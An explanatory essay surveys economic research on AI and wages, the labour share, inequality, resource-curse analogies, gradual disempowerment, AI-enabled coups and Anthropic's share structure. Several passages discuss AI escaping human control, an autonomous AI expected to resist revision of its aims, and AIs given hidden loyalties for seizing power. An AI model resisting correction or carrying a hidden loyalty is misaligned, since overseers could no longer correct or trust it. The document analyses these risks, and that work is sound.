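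The proposal would work by deliberately creating a dual economy. AIs that can own what they earn will accumulate capital, and ζ will rise. Salib and Goldstein note that governments seldom tax foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The same restraint would limit how much of the AIs' income people could claim. That limit may well be worth accepting to avoid a war, but the proposal does little for people who own nothing.

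### An autonomous AI with good aims

In the hopeful case where AI cannot be contained, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", a well-aligned autonomous AI runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. Everyone could in principle be rich without owning anything or having any work to sell.

For this to last, the AI must also be corrigible, by which they mean that it revises its aims as circumstances and human needs change, but keeps them stable when it improves itself. An AI that had fixed on the values of 2030 might serve people badly a century later. They expect an AI to resist such revision by default, because any new aim looks like a mistake when judged by the old one.

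It would also need a rule for weighing one person's welfare against another's. Suppose ten people share 100 units of goods. An AI that maximized only total consumption would rate giving each person 10 the same as giving one person 91 and the others 1 each. An AI that maximized only the welfare of the worst-off person would choose equal shares. One that maximized the sum of everybody's welfare might choose an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. Growiec and Prettner conclude that bad outcomes for many people remain plausible even if the AI's goals agree with humanity's in principle.

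Whichever rule the AI followed would in effect determine how property and income were distributed, and people who disliked it could not vote it out. They could change it only if the AI accepted correction from them. In that case, someone could restrain the AI after all, and how well everyone else lived would depend on who that was.

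## If AI can be used safely: what happens to wages and the labour share

Suppose instead that powerful AI reliably does what its operators want, that courts still enforce property rights, and that employers can either hire a person or run a machine. Most people live by selling their work, so their income depends on how often employers still hire people and how much they pay them.

Economists who model this case mostly agree that labour's share of income will shrink towards zero if machines can do everything. They disagree about whether machines will reach that point. They also seem to disagree about whether a tiny share means low pay, but some of that disagreement is only apparent, because their models make different comparisons.

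### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a bakery that buys more ovens has more use for bakers. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as a fully automatic bread machine can replace a baker.

To see how much this matters, take an economy that needs only thinking. People supply an amount H of it and machines supply an amount M, and each earns what an extra unit of its input adds to output. If the two are complements, output might be

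1 / (0.5/H + 0.5/M),

and if they are perfect substitutes, it might be

0.5 × H + 0.5 × M.

When H and M are both 1, output is 1 in either economy and people earn half of it. The table shows what happens when M grows to 100 while H stays at 1.

| | Output | People's income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, in either economy | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Afterwards, if complements | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
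| Afterwards, if substitutes | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

If machines complement human thinking, the extra machines achieve little because there is not enough human thinking to go with them, and this scarcity nearly quadruples people's income. If machines substitute for human thinking, the economy becomes about 25 times richer than in the first case, and people get none of the gain, though their pay does not fall.

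### Who earns what in three cases

Growiec and colleagues build the same distinction into a larger model, in which output is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

K is physical capital, including buildings, computers and robots. H is human cognitive work, AI is the work of AI software, and G combines the two into a single supply of instructions. Machines do all the physical work, but each needs a person or AI software to operate it. Capital and instructions are therefore always complements, like forklifts and drivers, which can't move goods without each other.

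The table gives the share of income that each input approaches in the long run, as AI grows faster than human work. The cases differ in whether AI complements human thinking or replaces it. Here π is some fixed fraction between 0 and 1.

| | Capital | Human work | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool in people's hands | π | 1 − π | 0 |
| AI fully takes over some essential tasks but not others | π | 1 − π | 0 |
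| AI can do every essential task | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same limits because some human work stays essential in both. In the second case, output rises much further before the shortage of people holds it back, and a large share of income may go to the AI software for longer in the meantime. In the third case, people are no longer the bottleneck. Software can spread to all available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners receive all the income.

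The software ends up earning nothing, even when it does all the thinking, because anyone who has a program can copy it almost for free, and inputs earn a lot only while they are scarce. However, that conclusion assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with the only copy of the best model could charge far more than that, so the owners of AI companies may earn more than this result implies.

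The model tracks shares of income and deliberately leaves much else unspecified, including how markets set wages, so it cannot show whether the people in the bottom row are poor.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, addresses that question in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI as knowing how to do every valuable kind of work with a finite amount of compute. All of this work could then be automated, but automating it would not always be worthwhile, because compute is limited at any given moment even if it keeps growing.

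Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. A growing economy needs more and more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. If the supply of this work stopped growing, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else expands. Possible examples include crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and, he suspects, academic economics.

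He proves that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. The amount of bottleneck work has to keep growing, and a fixed number of people cannot supply it. Suppose that people made all the deliveries, on the principle of comparative advantage, and AI did everything else. The economy would produce ever more goods, but the number of deliveries could not keep up, and it would soon be worth using AI for deliveries as well. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, because the compute needed to do it is worth more elsewhere.

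Once AI does some of the same work as a person, the person's wage is

wage = A × c,

where c is the compute needed to replace an hour of that person's work and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. If replacing an electrician for an hour takes 40 units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth 50 cents, the electrician earns $20 an hour. An employer would not pay more, because it could use compute instead. Competition between employers stops them from paying less. People whose supplementary jobs nobody automates earn less than this ceiling, since it would otherwise pay to automate them.

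The formula resembles the one for the highest wage an autonomous AI would pay if nobody could contain it. Here the employer is human, but the worker still competes with a machine on cost.

Before AGI, people and compute make each other more productive, so more compute makes a worker more valuable. After AGI, their contributions simply add together, and more compute no longer has this effect. The labour share can then fall close to zero without workers becoming poorer. If labour income stays at 100 while income from compute grows from 100 to 9,900, the labour share falls from 50% to 1%, even though no one's pay has dropped.

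Restrepo also cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and might in the long run reach 10^54, while one human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18. At the lower figure, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10^25, or 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers. If replacing people took as much computing as their brains do, the labour share could stay above half until compute had grown 80,000-fold. That would take about 44 years at the pace of 1980 to 2007, or eight if compute doubled every six months, as Growiec and colleagues report for frontier AI models. The share would probably start falling sooner, because computers already do many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses.

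Wages might rise even as labour's share of income vanishes. In a version of Restrepo's model where AI also does research, new technology makes each hour of work more productive. If compute grew by 10% a year, and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), his equations imply that wages would eventually grow by 5% a year and output by 15%. Workers' pay would double every 14 years, but it would keep shrinking relative to the income of those who own the compute.

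### How good the news about pay is

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before AGI, so average wages are too. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to an island without AI, work as they used to, and produce more than they earn in the AGI economy. In an efficient market, such a gain would not go unused, so wages cannot be lower.

This argument holds only if no inputs other than skill and compute are scarce. Workers who go back to farming by hand need fields, and the owners of AI may want to cover the same fields with solar panels. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, wages and land rents together would be at least as high as before. But wages could still fall if rents rose, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

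The theorem also doesn't imply that every worker gains. What happens to workers depends heavily on what delays automation on the path to AGI. If the delay comes from a shortage of compute, total wages rise steadily, though workers in a given occupation may lose ground while machines take over some of their tasks. If it comes from working out how to automate each task, enough compute is already available when somebody succeeds, so wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when machines learn its last task.

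Until that happens, workers whom machines cannot yet replace may earn a large premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares this to the current boom in data-centre construction, where some electricians earn $260,000 a year. In Restrepo's model, the premium lasts only while such workers are scarce.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a formal response to the chapter, raise several objections. The most important is that the theorem compares an AGI economy with one that has no automation, whereas today's workers already use many machines. Moving from today's partial automation to full automation might therefore leave them worse off.

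They add that wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job. A taxi driver who has memorised a city's streets loses that advantage when every driver has satellite navigation, even though somebody still has to drive. They also doubt that employers would keep paying workers the value of what they contribute if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

Their remaining objections are about growth. Restrepo assumes that doubling compute and skill together doubles output, but scarce materials such as rare earths might prevent this. His model also assumes people want the same mix of things however rich they become, whereas richer people spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. People may value some of these partly because humans provide them.

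Finally, Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual improvement in processor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. This is a good reason to expect a slower transition, but better algorithms may make up for much of the slowdown. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models.

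### How wages can collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) makes the point about starting from partial automation most clearly. It divides all work into very small tasks, which differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as technology improves. The tasks are complements, because the economy needs all of them.

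Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, so each worker adds less to output. The first effect is stronger initially, but the second later overtakes it.

The following figures come from putting invented numbers into their equations. There are ten units of capital per worker, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

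| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks, then falls by nearly four fifths, though output never falls. At the end, workers earn exactly what they would have earned without automation.

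This largely reconciles Korinek and Suh with Restrepo. His theorem implies that wages under AGI are no lower than in the top row, and the bottom row is consistent with that. But if the real economy resembled this one, its labour share of roughly 60% would put it close to the wage peak, not in the top row, and a worker could lose most of their wage without contradicting the theorem. The numbers are invented, so they do not show that this will happen, but they do show that a guarantee of wages "higher than before AGI" does not rule out a large fall from today's level.

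The table holds capital fixed, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. With a hundred units of capital per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2, because so much machinery would depend on the few tasks left to people. At 100% automation the wage would still be 1, because extra capital raises wages only while some tasks require people. Only better technology, which makes every input more productive, would then raise pay.

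Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to do, wages rise forever, much as they have over the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows up to ten times faster and wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation still leaves many hard tasks for people, and wages collapse but recover once capital has caught up. Even a temporary collapse could last long enough to ruin the rest of someone's working life.

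A shortage of natural resources, such as minerals, makes matters worse because growth can stall at the same time as wages collapse. This supports what Thompson and colleagues wrote about rare earths.

### Why hard tasks might keep labour valuable

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives more weight to the tasks that machines cannot yet do, which he calls weak links. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they could. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and automating that part made the rest more valuable. Jones expects ride-hailing drivers to do worse, since AI can take over their whole job.

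Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how strongly weak links could hold the economy back. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a fraction s of the economy, while nothing else changes. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work is perhaps a third, and unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by only about 19%. This result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, unlimited free cognitive work would more than triple output.

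Their estimates for the past also support Jones's view. They estimate that the share of tasks American businesses had automated rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42% over the same period. They estimated automation by asking ChatGPT, which they call a heroic measurement, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But machines clearly took over a great deal of work in those years, and workers still received most of the income.

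Falling prices are the main reason. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, points out that computers spread everywhere over 25 years while the share of national income paid for them fell from about 3% to 2%, because their price fell faster than their number grew. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* makes a similar point about farm machinery, which replaced most of the jobs in the economy without making workers poorer overall. If AI follows the same pattern, very little income will be spent on it even though it does an enormous amount of work, and most income will go to whatever remains scarce.

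Jones concludes that the labour share may not go to zero. The comparison with computers is a good reason to doubt that it will, but it doesn't prove that workers will keep a share of income. Human labour was the scarce input when computers became cheap, so the savings went to workers. If machines can do everything, the savings will go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land, energy or hardware.

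### The last few tasks

These models reach different conclusions mainly because they differ on whether some essential work will always need a person. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace any worker. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse for good if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever, provided enough complex tasks always remain.

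Jones and Tonetti simulate the same economy under three assumptions about how far automation eventually goes. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income goes to 100%. If 3% of tasks always need people, capital's share goes to zero and labour receives everything. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, capital's share stays at about 36%. All three versions fit the historical record, so we cannot tell from past automation which is right.

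The timing is almost as uncertain. With full automation, Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes after roughly two centuries if automation continues at its historical pace, but in about 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. If the labour share vanished in 2060 rather than 2200, the loss would affect people who are now at school.

Korinek and Suh note that a human brain is a physical object with finite computing power, which is one reason to expect full automation. It would be surprising if machines could never master some useful skill. Human work is more likely to last because customers or the law will insist on it. Jones observes that a phone can now beat the world's best chess players, yet more people than ever watch humans play. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that wages could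 keep growing after full automation becomes possible, as long as there are enough of these jobs.

Restrepo is more sceptical that people will prefer a human to a better machine. He asks whether parents would really refuse to let a far better machine treat their sick child because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for football, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could ever replace athletes.

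How much this protects workers depends on how spending on human company changes as people get richer. If customers always spent a tenth of their income on services that only people could provide, labour would get a tenth of a growing economy, and average pay would rise with it. If they spent a fixed sum instead, the labour share would still go to zero. Jobs that only people can do therefore sustain the labour share only if customers want more of that work, or pay more for it, as the economy grows.

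### From a falling share to inequality

Even if average pay held up, inequality would rise. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to the economists Trammell and Patel, whom Growiec and colleagues cite. The coefficient is above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, and ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

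Labour is spread fairly equally because each person has only their own to sell, but capital ownership is very unequal. When the labour share falls, a larger share of income goes to owners of capital, so inequality rises even if no rich family increases its share of the assets.

Suppose an economy has ten households and produces 100. Each household earns 6 in wages, and one of them also owns all the capital, which brings in 40. That household receives 46, about eight times as much as any other. Now let output grow to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%. Each household now earns 10 in wages, so all are better off. But the owner receives 910, which is 91 times as much as any other household.

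Whether this harms the other nine depends on what they need to buy. If AI makes food, clothing and medicine cheap, they may live better than they ever have. If they want a house in the same town as the owner, they may well be worse off, because the supply of land has not grown and the owner can outbid them. Thompson and colleagues think Restrepo's model leaves out positional goods like these, among other things.

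Owning a few shares would help a household only a little. Lichtenberg reports that Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, warned that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets. Governments could change who owns capital or tax the owners, but in these models neither happens automatically.

Inequality would also grow among workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into those whom AI can replace, such as customer-service staff, those who help to build AI, and those in neither group, such as teachers. As AI improves, total output rises but the replaceable workers' wages fall. Wages for workers like teachers keep pace with output, and AI builders' wages grow faster.

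While employers are still switching to AI, the ratio between AI builders' wages and replaceable workers' wages depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people do each kind of work. Retraining would therefore help the people who managed to move into building AI, but it would not narrow the wage gap between the two kinds of work. This model assumes that AI builders remain irreplaceable, which seems doubtful now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

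### Why the American figures do not settle it

The American labour share is already low. According to the International Business Times, employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure is lower than the 60% that economists often use, partly because it excludes self-employed people's earnings. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November and that employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

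The first of these figures is what we would expect if machines were replacing workers, but the other two are not. Mass replacement should raise output per hour sharply, but 2.1% is at the low end of the range for the past two years. A loss of 6,000 jobs is very small in a country with well over 100 million workers. The labour share was also falling before today's AI existed. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, so something other than AI must explain most of the rise.

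The models that predict a vanishing labour share assume that machines can do everything, which is not yet true. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says that any lasting effect of current AI would probably take years to appear in figures for employment, output or productivity.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI. In the modest case, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme case, it is 32% higher, but the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. If output without AI is set at 100, workers then receive 59.4 (45% of 132) instead of 60, so their total pay is almost the same as it would be without AI.

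The total does not show the large changes in who receives it. In the extreme case, wages in office, professional and other cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. The paper leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could reverse the wage gain in those other jobs.

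Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the figures for late 2026 would look much the same in the modest scenario as in the extreme one.

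## Who holds power once labour is no longer needed

A fully automated economy could make everyone rich. In the earlier example of ten households, output grew to 1,000, and the household that owned all the capital received 910. If a government took half of the 900 that came from capital and shared it equally among all ten, each of the other nine households would have 55, up from 6 before automation, and the owner would still have 505.

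Several writers doubt this would happen. They think ordinary people got a share of past growth largely because the powerful needed them, and that with safe AI the powerful would no longer need them. They do not assume that the owners of AI would be unusually cruel.

### The leverage argument

*The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest and not to his kindness. In the economy Smith described, helping other people was usually the best way to get rich. Machines have since multiplied what each worker can produce, but a thousand times zero is still zero, so owners have continued to need workers. The argument runs as follows:

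1. Workers can strike, which costs the owners money.
2. Owners gain from having workers who are healthy and educated, so they have some reason to put up with paying for hospitals and schools.
3. People can revolt, and soldiers may refuse to fire on them.
4. Obedient AI and robots can do the work of both the workers and the soldiers.
5. The people who control the AI then share its output only if they want to.

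Owners would gain nothing from customers whose only money came from the owners. If an owner gives a family 100 and the family spends it in the owner's shop, the owner gets the money back but has fewer goods. In the post's scenario, about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, trade with one another and leave everybody else to fend for themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing capital to pay everyone an income, but the post argues that this would rely on the owners' benevolence.

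The argument moves too quickly from losing the power to strike to losing all power. Pensioners cannot strike, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But a vote matters only if officials and soldiers carry out the result. A president who loses an election normally has to leave because too few people would obey a president who stayed. If machines did the work of those people, whether the president left would depend on who controlled the machines. The argument's third step therefore matters more than its first, and automating an army would be more dangerous than automating a factory.

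The post considers five ways out and is not fully satisfied with any of them.

| Way out | How it might help | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI autonomous and spread it widely | No owner could monopolise it | It would create many other dangers |
| Build AI but no robots | Farms and mines would still need people | A world that failed to stop AI would probably not stop at robots, and people would be back to hard manual labour |
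| Depend on people to guide AI's values | People could earn a living by rating its answers or thinking up projects for it | This may not support a whole society |
| Keep AI a tool that acts only on human direction | People would still make the moral choices | It means deliberately limiting AI, and it is hard to see what would keep the limits in place |
| Give everyone a veto over how AI is used | People would have control as well as income | It is hard to design, and might work only within one country |

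According to the post, the tool option is the best chance. But that option would give most people leverage only if AI needed a lot of directing. If one person could direct a million AIs, the owners would need very few people.

The veto is the most original suggestion. Shareholders in an AI company can't enforce their rights if a handful of people control the AI, so the post proposes that everyone hold part of a cryptographic key that the AI needs before it will accept an order. The post leaves open how to let millions of people block an order together without letting one person freeze the country. Cryptographers can already do something like this by splitting a key among n people so that any k of them can use it. An order then fails if n − k + 1 people withhold their parts. With 100 million holders and a threshold of 95 million, that would take 5,000,001 people.

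The remaining problems are practical. Nobody could study every order, so most people would probably let software approve orders for them. The lock would also be useless if the owners could train another AI without it.

### States that live off oil

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages collects more when its citizens are educated and healthy, while one that gets its revenue from oil loses little by neglecting them.

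Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, which they call the intelligence curse. Governments would get their money from AI companies and have no financial reason to educate anyone. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would have little incentive to fund the schools.

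The Democratic Republic of Congo is their starkest example, though not their best evidence. It has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and years of war would probably have kept the country poor anyway.

Rulers can live off oil without neglecting their people, as a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog shows. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

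Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This explains Oman's generosity, so Oman fits the leverage argument quite well, but it gives little reassurance about AI. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to remove the threat of revolt, and they point out that a ruler who makes concessions under pressure can withdraw them later.

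Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine's argument. It gets about 30% of its public revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. They stress how few countries are as well governed as Norway. Still, many rich countries will have institutions much more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's when advanced AI arrives.

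A more serious limit of the comparison is that Norway's government still needs its citizens. About 70% of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on people's work, and Norwegians staff its police, army and ministries. Norway's example therefore shows that a good government can share a windfall, but not whether a government would stay good after it stopped needing its citizens.

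AI could be worse for people than oil in one way and better in another. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and AI does not. But AI could make it very cheap to support everyone. If giving everyone a comfortable life cost as much as the whole economy produces today, and output grew a hundredfold, the cost would be only 1% of output. Drago and Laine reply that greed has no natural stopping point, and that a state which taxed AI to support its people could fall behind its competitors. At 1% the handicap would be small, so even mildly benevolent rulers might accept it, but people would still have no way to make them do so.

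### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if nobody tried to take it from them and AI improved only gradually. People now influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting and boycotting, but also just by taking part in them. For example, a government's orders pass through thousands of officials who can object or delay. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

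The process could begin in the economy. American consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income, so human wants and abilities shape most of what the economy does. Here too, competition would push companies to leave decisions to AI. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them less useful to employers even before the AI arrives. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous while a growing part of the economy serves purposes nobody chose, and in the worse one they cannot afford land, energy or food.

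Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can produce, spread and respond to ideas without people, so this limit on the damage may disappear. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 showed an unstable personality that called itself Sydney. People wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

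The state would need citizens less as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could predict protests and stop them before they grew. It could also draft laws too complicated for people to follow without help. Elections would continue, but politicians might approve decisions they did not understand and could not easily change.

Kulveit and colleagues think the problem could spread between these systems, even though governments regulate companies and voters choose governments. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty. But people then depend on the state for their income when it no longer needs them. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax and winning over public opinion.

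This is why they think aligning individual AI systems is not enough. Even if every AI does exactly what its operator wants, the AIs together may produce a society that hardly any of the operators would have chosen. A company's AI might lobby for weaker regulation, a ministry's AI might save money by cutting public consultations, and a broadcaster's AI might find the programmes that people cannot stop watching. Similarly, factories that each run as intended can together kill the life in a river.

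Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible pressures, but they do not measure how strong those pressures are or show that people could not resist them.

### Would the owners lose power too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If machines earn all the income, it goes to the people who own them. AIs that earned wages would probably save little, because developers could keep adding AIs until wages barely covered the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

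People who kept their wealth would also keep much of their influence over culture, because they would decide what to pay for. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and governments. With honest advice from aligned AI, they should see that they were about to lose power and agree to prevent it. According to the post, the main dangers are therefore misaligned AI and the concentration of power among a few people. The post's guess is that either is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering everyone.

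Some of the paper's authors replied in the discussion below the post by asking whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be heading towards dictatorship. Holding formal power may not help much. In Britain, for example, the tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it.

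Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. This is a good objection because it suggests that people at the top will notice a threat to their power and fight back, and with an obedient army of machines they might win.

The paper's argument about property is better. People who lived entirely on investments could not fall back on wages if they lost them, as workers can, so they would depend much more on the state to protect what they owned. One participant who defended the paper added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic while those companies grew. That is a reason to expect a few people to own most of the wealth, but not to expect AIs to own it, since the same rules would exclude most AIs.

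Competition is the hardest part of the dispute. One author imagines leaders accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI does as it pleases. Leaders who refused might lose to those who accepted. This is most likely if trustworthy AI always performs worse than AI that nobody has checked.

The size of the handicap makes a large difference, and so does how long it lasts. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, which AI can increase by 20% a year. One group waits three months to make sure that its AI will serve its members. Its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to about 49% and stays there. If human supervision instead reduces its growth to 18% a year permanently, its share falls to 30% after fifty years and keeps falling. The critics are probably right if making AI trustworthy sets owners back only once, because owners can then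 leave everything to their AI and still get what they want. Kulveit and colleagues have a much stronger case if the handicap is permanent.

The two sides predict much the same loss of influence for someone who owns little. They disagree mainly about whether a few people would keep their influence.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

A small group might also take power on purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing a country has so far required the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. AI would remove this protection if it could replace enough soldiers, officials and technical experts.

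Drago and Laine draw an ancient parallel from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Rulers could later arm many ordinary men with iron, and power became less concentrated. A machine army controlled by a few people would have an effect on power closer to that of bronze.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three conditions that would make such a seizure easier:

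- Leaders have AI that is loyal to them personally and not to the law or the institution they run.
- Somebody has given an AI a hidden loyalty, and other people use it without knowing.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far more capable than anyone else's.

None of these conditions requires AI to escape human control. An AI that always obeys its operator could fully meet the first condition if that operator were a head of state. Refusing unlawful orders would make it safer but less obedient. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies could also help bring about the third condition, even if it made accidents less likely. Outside inspectors could look for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies could share access to the best systems, but both measures need to be in place before anyone tries to take power.

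### Who would decide at Anthropic

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how easily ownership and control can come apart. The company filed its plan in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains its unusual classes of shares, of which these four matter most here:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
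|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Anthropic still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder, though he is not one of the seven.

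Each of the seven also has about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg's other figures imply that together they hold roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2%, but they would keep the controlling vote. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. So any four of the seven can decide almost every shareholder vote, apart from the election of the directors whom the trust chooses.

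Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of them empty. Its members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and the public did not elect them. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. The founders' special share disappears if their joint company has fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

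According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a vote. This weakens the reply that people will be safe because they own capital. If most people lived on shares like these, they could be rich and still have no say in how the company used its AI or who it sold the AI to.

The arrangement is not unusual, since 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. It may make the company safer, because founders who cannot lose a vote can refuse investors who want faster growth and less caution. Giving other shareholders more votes would not give the public control either, because rich people and large funds own most shares. For now, governments can regulate and tax the company, whatever its founders want. The founders' votes would matter much more if governments came to depend on the company's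 AI to enforce their laws.

### What evidence could settle it

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If AI companies began to supply a share as large as oil's, they would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

That would show that a government needed its citizens less, but not that it had begun to neglect them. A better test is what happens to schools, health care and civil liberties after the revenue changes. The leverage argument would look much weaker if democracies kept funding these services and protecting these liberties for decades after most people had stopped working, and much stronger if services declined even though voters wanted them and the country could easily afford them.

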